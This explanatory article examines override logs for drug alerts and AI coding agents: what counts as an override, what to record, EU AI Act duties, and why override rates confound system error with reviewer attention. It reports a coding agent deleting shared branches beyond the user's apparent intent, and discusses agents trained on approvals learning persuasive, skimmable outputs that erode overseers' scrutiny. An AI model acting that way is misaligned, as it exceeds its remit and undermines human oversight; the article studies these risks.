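# Human override logs: measuring AI reliability and reviewer attention, and the risks of training on them

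## What an override is and why people log it

An override is a reviewer's decision to go against what an AI or other automated system advised or was about to do. An override log records every output shown to a reviewer and whether the reviewer approved, rejected, edited or dismissed it. The log should include acceptances as well as overrides, because both are needed to calculate the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers overrode. Researchers have studied such records in hospitals for about twenty years, because prescribing software produces warnings that doctors can dismiss. Software companies now collect them for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence and may stop to ask permission.

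Laws and company policies treat the power to override as part of human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They point out that the EU's AI Act explicitly calls for people to be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. An override log shows how often people use their power to override.

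Suppose a doctor orders a new drug in a hospital's electronic prescribing system. The software finds a medicine in the patient's record that can react badly with the new one, and it shows a drug-interaction alert, which ideally also explains how to avoid or reduce the risk. The doctor dismisses the alert and places the order. This is an override. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021) uses the term for ignoring a warning as well as for dismissing it. Doctors can have good reasons to override an alert. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) collected the reasons doctors give for overriding a related kind, the drug-allergy alert. These include that the patient has tolerated the drug before and that the benefit outweighs the risk.

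The other running example is a programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, includes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent has to ask before it runs a command, the programmer can override it by refusing the deletion or by changing the command to spare the shared copies.

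The log entry for such a decision can be very short and leave out the reason. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation for its Cowork agent, the entry for a permission decision contains only the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a code for the source of the decision, such as a person's click or a setting.

That gap matters because very different reviewers can take the same action, and a justified override can leave the same log entry as a fatal one. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, because the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have known of an exception. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) also describes overrides as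 frequently justified, but notes links to medication errors and to serious harm, including deaths, in cases where a clinician missed something important.

### Warning systems and acting systems

The drug alert and the coding agent differ in who acts and who checks. A warning system checks what a person does, and the person overrides it by dismissing the warning. The doctor, for example, had already decided to prescribe when the alert appeared. An acting system acts or decides while a person checks, and the person overrides it by blocking or changing the action. The programmer did not write the delete command and is seeing it for the first time.

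This difference determines how an inattentive reviewer affects the override rate. Someone who isn't really reading clicks whatever lets the work continue. The doctor dismisses the warning because the order can't go through until it's gone, while the programmer approves the command because the agent sits idle until it gets an answer. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer complained that answering every request cancels out the time the agent saves, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

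| | Warning system | Acting system |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person | The system |
| Who checks | The system | A person |
| Running example | A doctor and a drug-interaction alert | A programmer and a coding agent's command |
| What an override does | Dismisses the warning | Blocks or changes the action |
| The click that lets work continue | Override | Acceptance |
| Override rate of a reviewer who never reads | 100% | 0% |

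The bottom row holds however good or bad the system is. So when judging reviewers' attention, a high override rate is worrying for drug alerts, while a low one is worrying for a coding agent. Doctors in a hospital may dismiss 95% of interaction alerts, which would not be unusual among the rates that *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) lists. Programmers may reject 3% of an agent's requests, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both rates can be signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

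Perfectly attentive reviewers would also produce exactly these rates if 95% of the warnings were irrelevant and 97% of the commands were harmless. Both conditions are plausible. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), respondents involved in hospital governance described leaders who feared a missing alert more than an unnecessary one, and a hospital run that way will show its doctors a great many useless warnings. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In both settings, then, reviewers can produce a high rate whether they judge each case well or don't judge it at all.

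Inattention also lets through different parties' mistakes. When a doctor dismisses a valid warning without reading it, the doctor's own error reaches the patient even though the software caught it. A programmer who approves a coding agent's bad command without reading it lets through the agent's error, which the programmer was there to catch.

Some products contain both kinds of system. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so that the agent no longer asks the user about each command. Instead, a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and risky) blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route but sometimes asks the user to approve the command. A user who approves it accepts the agent's command and also overrides the classifier's decision. Anyone reading such a product's log needs to know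 which system's output the user was judging.

### How attention fails

Alert fatigue is the loss of proper engagement with alerts when too many appear or too many are irrelevant. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition and lists mental overload, desensitisation and distrust as proposed causes. An older definition, quoted by Légat and colleagues, covers only declining responsiveness to a type of alert that a doctor keeps seeing. The newer definition is better for interpreting logs, because a doctor who stops responding to worthless alerts becomes less responsive without giving worse care. The harm comes when the habit spreads to alerts that matter. Junior doctors in Australia interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described failing to notice alerts, skimming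 them with mental shortcuts, or finding them too laborious to interpret. A similar problem occurs in programming, where Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues say that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. With this bias, even a programmer who has not tired of the requests may read the delete command, doubt it and still let it pass because the agent is usually right. Bias and fatigue therefore both lower the override rate in an acting system. In a warning system they have opposite effects, because a doctor who trusts the software too much will obey false warnings that a tired colleague would have dismissed. The same doctor may also take the absence of a warning as proof that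 an order is safe, and a log of warnings does not record that mistake.

Attention also declines during long monitoring, even without false alarms. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018) defines as a falling probability of detecting rare, critical events as time on the task increases. Interest in it began with radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance got worse over a watch. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023), the decline in the psychologist Mackworth's two-hour task was most prominent after 30 minutes, and later experiments found it could set in after five. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes a continuing debate between theories that attribute the decline to exhausted mental resources, motivation or mind wandering. The laboratory task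 is more like a programmer watching a mostly reliable agent all afternoon than a doctor seeing scattered alerts during a shift, though the programmer also has other things to do between requests.

### A measurement and a source of training data

People keep override logs partly to find out what is happening. A hospital committee can look for alerts that nearly everyone dismisses and consider retiring them. A security team can trace which actions an agent took and who allowed them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a file changing, and leave defenders to work out why. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can therefore export users' prompts and approval decisions alongside the results. More than half of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed asked for persistent information or audit logs. Auditors have a further reason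 to want a log, because it seems to offer an error rate for the system and a test of its reviewers' attention, both from data that already exist.

The same entries also look like ready-made training data, since each one pairs an output with a human response and can be collected without extra work. A hospital could train a model to predict which warnings doctors will dismiss, and hide those. A company could train an agent to produce whatever users approve, or build a permission system that automatically grants what a user has granted before. Salerno and colleagues object to the permission system. They argue that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that clicking "allow" many times is not by itself evidence that a user wants the system to make that decision for them.

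For a log to be useful for measurement, its contents should not affect which outputs reviewers see or their reasons for accepting or overriding them. Measurement alone can break this condition. If a manager judges reviewers by their override rate, the reviewers have a reason to override more or less often, whatever is on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues raise this risk when they discuss monitoring reviewers, and identify it as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. An organisation can limit the damage by keeping the log out of performance reviews. Training on the log can't avoid breaking the condition, because its purpose is to change what the system does next.

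Suppose a hospital's software shows 1,000 warnings a month and doctors dismiss 950 of them, an override rate of 95%. The hospital trains a model on those dismissals and uses it to hide 800 warnings a month, all of which the doctors would have dismissed. Doctors now see 200 warnings and dismiss 150, an override rate of 75%. The rate fell even though no warning has become more accurate and doctors are reading them no more carefully. If ten of the 800 hidden warnings were valid ones that doctors would have dismissed out of habit, the new log has no record of them, so nobody studying it will find them.

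In a system that takes actions, the reviewer keeps seeing requests, but the requests change. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not tested experimentally. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. Training counts the approval as a success, and the system shifts towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the overseer's scrutiny. Approval rates are hard to interpret even without the full loop. If the rate rises from 97% to 99% after training on approvals, the agent may have learned to propose better commands or only to describe its commands more persuasively, and the log would show the same additional "accept" entries in either case.

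## Deciding what counts as an override and what to record

An override rate depends on what counts as an override and what that count is divided by. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between hospitals and their software, but different counting methods can produce gaps just as large.

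### The unit

Overrides can be counted per alert, order, action or session. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed about 4.4 million alerts from two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 97.8% of the alerts for outpatients and 93.6% of those for inpatients. But the software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient medication order and only about 0.4 for every outpatient one, so there were 303 overrides per 100 medications ordered for inpatients and 38 for outpatients. A committee trying to reduce interruptions should start with the wards, even though the override rate per alert is slightly higher in the outpatient clinics.

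The choice matters for coding agents too. If programmers reject 3% of an agent's requests and the rejections fall at random, about 60% of 30-request sessions will contain at least one rejection (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60). "Users reject 3% of actions" and "users step in during most sessions" would then both be true of the same log. Recording every alert or action separately, with identifiers for its order and session, is safest because an analyst can group single entries later but can't split a session total back into decisions.

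The denominator of an override rate should include only outputs that the reviewer could override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers American primary care practices where the most serious drug interaction alerts forced the prescriber to drop a drug and the mildest did not interrupt. Only at the middle level could the prescriber choose between cancelling the order and overriding the alert. Including the forced cancellations in the denominator would lower the override rate without any change in how prescribers behaved.

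### Repeats and partial edits

One decision can set off several alerts. In the Saudi hospitals, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could flag each extra strength as a duplicate drug. Duplicate-drug alerts made up almost 80% of the total, but removing them all would only raise the override rate from 95.2% to 96.9%, because reviewers overrode them about as often as other alerts. Repeats distort the rate when reviewers respond to them differently from other alerts.

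An agent's override rate may well differ depending on whether it is counted by action or by task. If a programmer refuses three versions of a delete command and approves the fourth, the override rate by action is 75%, but for the task there was one objection, which the agent eventually met. The log needs to link the four requests so that an analyst can tell an agent that keeps retrying a refused command from a programmer who rejects many unrelated things.

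A partial edit counts as following an alert but as overriding an agent. A doctor who lowers a dose after a dose alert has followed the warning, while a programmer who narrows a delete command before letting it run has overridden the agent. Alsaidan and colleagues distinguished between doctors cancelling the order, modifying it, and overriding the alert without making any changes.

Someone has to decide how much of a change is enough to count. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied an emergency department in Seoul and wrote a separate rule for each type of alert. A doctor overrode an interaction alert by prescribing both drugs, and a dose alert by leaving the dose-related parts of the order, such as the daily dosage, unchanged. As written, the dose rule would count a trivial reduction as compliance even if the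 dose stayed too high. Counting a corrected spelling in a code comment as an override of a coding agent would be a similar mistake. Storing the text before and after each edit lets someone apply a stricter rule later.

### Delayed reversals

The Seoul department also shows how much a delayed reversal can matter. Its alerts appear as a line of text in the order form and need no response, so researchers have to infer the doctor's decision from what happened to the order. Under their rules, Yoo and colleagues found an override rate of 63.8%. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) later studied the same department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. They also counted an alert as overridden if the doctor dropped the order after the alert but gave the same patient the identical prescription within 48 hours.

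They examined 382 alerts, 200 of them logged as overridden and 182 as not. After reading the patients' records, they counted 355 overrides (92.9%), so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances had ended with the prescription going through. Yoo and colleagues had found their rules 95% accurate against two clinicians' reading of sample alerts, but a check like that only tests whether the rules apply the chosen definition, not whether the definition should include re-orders.

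Park and colleagues calculated the 92.9% from 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, sampling up to ten overridden and ten non-overridden cases of each, so it is not a rate for the whole department. They compare it with 61.9% from one of their earlier studies, which used only the log, and say that the choice of alerts and a change of alert database may also have contributed to the gap. The 48-hour rule also counts as overrides cases in which a doctor withdraws a drug, sees a new blood test and prescribes it again the next day, even though that doctor may have taken the warning seriously. A shorter window would exclude some of these cases but would also miss doctors who just waited before re-entering the order.

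In a hypothetical log, doctors enter 80 prescriptions that each trigger an alert. Re-entering some of them triggers 20 more, so the log holds 100 alerts.

| What the doctor did | Prescriptions | Alerts | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the alert at once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Withdrew the order, re-entered it within 48 hours and dismissed the second alert | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Withdrew the order for good | 20 | 20 | 0 |
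| Total | 80 | 100 | 60 |

Counting each alert by the immediate response gives 60 overrides out of 100, or 60%. Counting each prescription by where it stood after 48 hours gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. (If the analyst counts alerts but applies the 48-hour rule, the 20 withdrawals that did not last also become overrides, and the rate is 80%.) A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second between annual reports would appear to have a worsening problem.

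When an AI system takes actions, the reversal usually runs the other way, as when a programmer approves a change and undoes it twenty minutes later. The log should keep the original approval and add the reversal as a new, linked entry. Overwriting the approval with the final result would destroy evidence about the reviewer's attention at the time.

### Outputs that nobody saw

A reviewer can't accept or override an action they were never shown. Suppose an agent tries to run 500 commands and asks a programmer to approve 100 of them, and the programmer refuses five. The override rate is 5% of the commands reviewed. If the log counts the other 400 as acceptances, perhaps because a standing permission let them through without a prompt, the rate falls to 1%. An analyst can use the decision-source code in Cowork's log to remove such automatic approvals from the count.

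Outputs that nobody saw still belong in the log, with their own label and the reason they went unseen. Pharmacists at the hospital in the earlier example, which hid 800 of its 1,000 monthly warnings, could then check a sample of the hidden ones. The Seoul alerts are harder to classify because the software displayed the text, but the log doesn't record whether the doctor looked at it.

### What recorded reasons are worth

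Requiring reviewers to give a reason may not separate good overrides from careless ones. The Saudi system required doctors to pick a reason from a menu whenever they overrode an alert, but 37.7% of the 4.2 million overrides were recorded as "No Overridden Reason Selected". Another 43% were recorded as "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that an override took place. Doctors typed something in the free-text box in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

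More specific menus produce more specific answers, but those answers may not be true. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the most common reason was "Will monitor", at 33%. Slight and colleagues checked whether the monitoring happened. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and read the medical records for the overrides they considered appropriate. In 121 of these cases the prescriber had chosen "Will monitor as recommended", but a test followed within the set time in only 43 (35.5%). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Prescribers with lower override rates were not sampled and may follow through more often.

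A missing reason doesn't prove that an override was careless. Slight and colleagues found a potential reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 cases in which prescribers had chosen "Other" and explained nothing. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the most common stock reasons, including "Will monitor", give limited insight into alert fatigue. A doctor can choose "Will monitor" after careful thought, or because they are tired and want to dismiss the alert.

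A recorded reason is most useful when somebody can check it. A later reader can check "will monitor" by looking for a test by a certain date, and "patient has already tolerated combination" by looking for an earlier prescription, but "clinical judgement" gives them nothing to look for. A short menu of checkable reasons, plus an option to admit "no time to assess", would probably produce better data than a compulsory text box.

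### The fields of a usable record

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| What was shown | An independent expert can judge the output from the information the reviewer had |
| Response, including the text of any edit | Analysts can recalculate the rate under another definition |
| Time taken | Analysts can find responses too fast for anyone to have read the output |
| Position in the session | Analysts can compare early responses with late ones |
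| Reviewer | Analysts can separate one person's habit from a fault in the system |
| Reason | Investigators can sort overrides and check the claims in them |
| Later outcome | Investigators can see whether a reversal, a promised test or harm followed |
| System version | Analysts can compare rates before and after an update |

What the reviewer was shown is the hardest field to recover afterwards. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could demonstrate six months later what a clinician saw, which model version was running and whether intervention was still possible. Phiri believes that many organisations can prove an override took place but far fewer can reconstruct its context. The post cites no survey to support this, but a reply by Royce Priem gives a good practical reason to worry: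 what was on the screen and whether the action could still be stopped can be captured only at that moment. Saving the underlying data isn't enough if the software later displays it differently.

The later outcome needs a deadline, because without one a promised test can never be counted as missed. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for a test after an override involving methotrexate and twelve weeks for a creatine kinase test. The version field would have helped in Seoul, where the change of alert database makes it harder to attribute the higher rate to the new definition. Yoo and colleagues used the reviewer field to compare ranks and found that trainee doctors overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. This contradicted the common expectation that experienced doctors dismiss more alerts because they already know the information in them.

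### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk systems, and divides these duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. The current text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database. These include the identity of the people who verified a match.

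*Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can override it, understand its limits, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can build a warning about automation bias into the product, but the deployer sets the workload and shift lengths.

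Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, which may include data from deployers. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

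None of these articles defines an override rate or explicitly requires a log of how long a reviewer took. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, complain that the Act sets detailed obligations with limited operational guidance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* offers a stricter interpretation, in which a log of inputs, outputs and model versions does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share a high-risk task. The paper proposes also recording the points at which someone exercised oversight, changes in who had authority, and who made the final decision. A regulator might accept less than this interpretation requires. But a hospital that followed only the text of the articles could keep a compliant log and still be unable to calculate how often its staff override the system.

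These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A drug-alert system would fall under the later date if it qualifies as high-risk AI within a medical device. Programming is not a listed use, so most coding agents' permission logs will probably fall outside these rules. The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by that month.

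### Staff privacy

A log that names reviewers, times their responses and tracks their mistakes is also a record of employees at work. Staff may reasonably object that managers will use it against them, and that fear alone could distort their responses. A doctor might follow a useless alert to avoid explaining why they dismissed it, or pick "Will monitor" because it sounds diligent. A programmer could refuse a harmless command now and then to look attentive.

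Dropping identities avoids this but loses a lot of information. Alsaidan and colleagues removed the physicians' identifiers, and their results compare types of alert, not doctors. Slight and colleagues had prescribers' names, so they could establish that 37 of the 62 heavy overriders had inappropriately overridden at least three of their eight sampled alerts. The problem was therefore common in this group, which would point towards changing the alerts or the training instead of disciplining a few people.

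But a stable code for each prescriber would have produced that finding just as well as a name. The AI Act leaves room for such codes, since Article 12 expressly requires the identity of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It doesn't specifically require employers to explain what the override log will hold or who can read it, but those who want honest responses should explain both.

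Codes protect people less well in small teams. If only one cardiologist works nights, the time and the department are enough to identify them. A hospital can reduce the risk by giving analysts only the shift and the doctor's rank, and by leaving the key that links codes to names with someone outside the line of management. That person would use it after a serious incident, when investigators need to speak to the reviewer. Some staff still won't trust the keyholder. To learn how much naming reviewers affects their overrides, an organisation could introduce named logs in some wards and coded logs in others, then compare how the override rates change.

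## Why the override rate alone cannot tell a bad system from an inattentive reviewer

A company can define overrides carefully, log every field and still not know whether an override rate of 3% is a good sign, because the rate depends on both the system's mistakes and how reviewers respond to them. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, an essay on delegating work to AI agents, makes the related point that if reviewers only have to approve or reject an output, they can meet that requirement without understanding anything about it.

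### One equation with three unknowns

Let e be the error rate, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let h be the correct override rate, the chance that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, and f the mistaken override rate, the chance that the reviewer overrides a right one. Out of 10,000 outputs, 10,000·e are wrong, and the reviewer overrides a fraction h of those. The remaining 10,000·(1 − e) are right, and the reviewer overrides a fraction f of them. Adding the two groups of overrides and dividing by 10,000 gives the override rate r:

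r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The log gives r but not e, h or f, because each entry records what the reviewer did but not whether the output was right. Many combinations of e, h and f produce the same r. Here are three hypothetical coding agents, each with 10,000 reviewed actions and 300 overrides.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 300 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Wrong actions overridden | 300 | 272 | 50 |
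| Right actions overridden | 0 | 28 | 250 |
| Override rate, r | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Error rate, e | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Correct override rate, h | 100% | 13.6% | 50% |
| Mistaken override rate, f | 0% | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| Errors that get through, e(1 − h) | 0 (0%) | 1,728 (17.28%) | 50 (0.5%) |

Agent A has perfect reviewers. Agent B gets a fifth of its actions wrong, and its reviewers stop fewer than one in seven of the bad ones. Agent C makes the fewest mistakes of the three, but its reviewers miss half of those mistakes, and most of their overrides block harmless commands.

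Agent B's reviewers are plausible, because real reviewers also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs.

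The equation can also be written as r = f + e·(h − f), so the system's errors raise the override rate only to the extent that h exceeds f. With the *EduPanel* figures, r = 10% + 0.34·e. Reviewers like these would override 10% of the outputs of a flawless system, and only 16.8% of the outputs of a system that was wrong a fifth of the time. If reviewers override right and wrong outputs equally often, h equals f and the override rate is the same however often the system is wrong.

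### How fatigue changes the rate

When a tired programmer approves more of a coding agent's commands, h falls, and usually f as well, so more errors get through.

In a warning system, a wrong output is a warning that doesn't apply, so dismissing it is correct. Fatigue causes harm by raising f, the share of valid warnings that doctors dismiss. If doctors dismiss 950 of 1,000 drug warnings and exactly those 950 were irrelevant, they have made no mistakes. But if only 900 were irrelevant and doctors dismissed 95% of both the irrelevant and the valid warnings, the log would show the same 950 dismissals, including 95 of the 100 valid warnings.

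Watching the rate over time doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose programmers override 4% of an agent's actions in January and 2% in June. In January the agent was wrong 5% of the time, and the programmers caught 80% of its errors without blocking anything harmless, so 100 errors per 10,000 actions got through. If the agent's error rate has since halved and the programmers still catch 80%, only 50 get through in June. If the agent is no better and the programmers now catch 40%, 300 get through. The override rate is 2% in both cases, so the decline alone doesn't show that the programmers have become less attentive, although Kovrr's *human in the loop how to tell review is real*, a software vendor's post, describes a rate that declines with familiarity as "automation bias visible in the data rather than inferred".

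### Ability and readiness to override

The reviewer's contribution to the override rate also has two parts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make simple decisions about uncertain signals, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their readiness to override.

Each command a programmer reads leaves some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong commands seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some bad commands look innocent and some good ones look alarming. The programmer overrides any command that seems more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Under the convention used here,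 a positive c means reluctance to override. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½·[z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.025) ≈ −1.96.

For Agent B's reviewers this gives d′ ≈ 1.6 and c ≈ 1.9, and for Agent C's d′ ≈ 2.0 and c ≈ 1.0. Agent A's perfect reviewers have no finite score. The two teams differ somewhat in ability and a lot in willingness to object. If Agent B's reviewers kept their own ability but adopted the other team's threshold, they would catch about 860 of the 2,000 errors instead of 272, and block about 300 harmless actions instead of 28. If they had the other team's ability but kept their own threshold, they would catch only about 360 errors.

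The override rate can rise without the system getting worse, because a reviewer's threshold for rejecting its output can shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work, and whether the evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. As the claims grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The models as a group caught at least 99% of the bad ones throughout. For a reviewer like the most susceptible model, the override rate would rise from about 79% to 98% while the recommendations stayed the same. Two of the five models barely changed. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always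 on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers handle hidden errors.

Tiredness could affect either quantity. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) write that an observer who loses sensitivity catches fewer targets and raises more false alarms, while one who adopts a stricter threshold catches fewer targets but also raises fewer false alarms. They warn that the two changes can't be told apart if false alarms start close to zero. That is likely to be a problem with coding agents. Agent B's reviewers blocked only 28 of 8,000 harmless actions, so f has very little room to fall.

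A high c doesn't prove that reviewers are reading carefully and giving the agent the benefit of the doubt. If Agent C's reviewers started approving half of the requests without reading them, h and f would both halve. Their d′ would drop from 2.0 to 1.6 and their c would rise from 1.0 to 1.5, so much of their inattention would look like reluctance to override.

### Why people override less when errors are rare

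A sensible reviewer should demand stronger evidence before overriding a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose a programmer reviews an agent's commands, and letting a bad command through does 20 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The programmer should then override a command when the odds that it is bad are better than 1 to 20. Those odds depend on what the programmer sees and on how often the agent errs. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 4, so the programmer should override even a command that looks somewhat more like the agent's good ones than its bad ones. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the programmer should override only if the command has features that are roughly five times as common, or more, in bad commands as in good ones. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018)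 applies the same principle to people working with automated warnings. It calculates the best threshold from how common the targets are, how well the observer detects them and what each outcome is worth.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the time people spend checking AI drafts. In its model, the longer a reviewer searches for an error, the more likely they are to find it. The example assumes that finding an error in a flawed draft takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with it later takes 600 if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5/590). Above that point, a reviewer who minimises total time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts however good the system is. As the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the best checking time drops from about 16 minutes to about 4, and the share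 of errors caught (h) falls from 96% to 58%. The model has no mistaken overrides, so the override rate (r) falls from about 19% to about 1%. Below an error rate of 0.85%, the reviewer should stop checking, and the override rate should be zero.

This only works if the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people, whom they told that a model was right most of the time but not always. Participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong, so more checking time may not make up for too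 much initial trust.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found much the same in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The false positive rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that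 could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference, though they seem unlikely to have tried less hard with what they took to be real patients.

Most of this research attributes the misses to a stricter threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target", while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

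A newer explanation is that people stop concentrating. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and the target's rarity together. The researchers still think rarity probably has some direct effect. The distinction matters because breaks might help a wandering mind but won't change a threshold that the reviewer has good reason to hold. An override log shows fewer overrides in both cases.

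It is less clear how strongly the effect applies to people reviewing an AI system. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but programmers approving commands mostly don't get that feedback. In some classification experiments without it, people shifted the other way and began to count more borderline cases as the rare category. Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback, yet they still found more misses. A programmer's misses will therefore probably rise as an agent improves, but the laboratory figures don't reliably predict by how much.

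Valid warnings are rare among drug alerts. If the effect carries over, a hospital that adds hundreds of irrelevant alerts makes its doctors more likely to dismiss the valid ones, even if those haven't changed.

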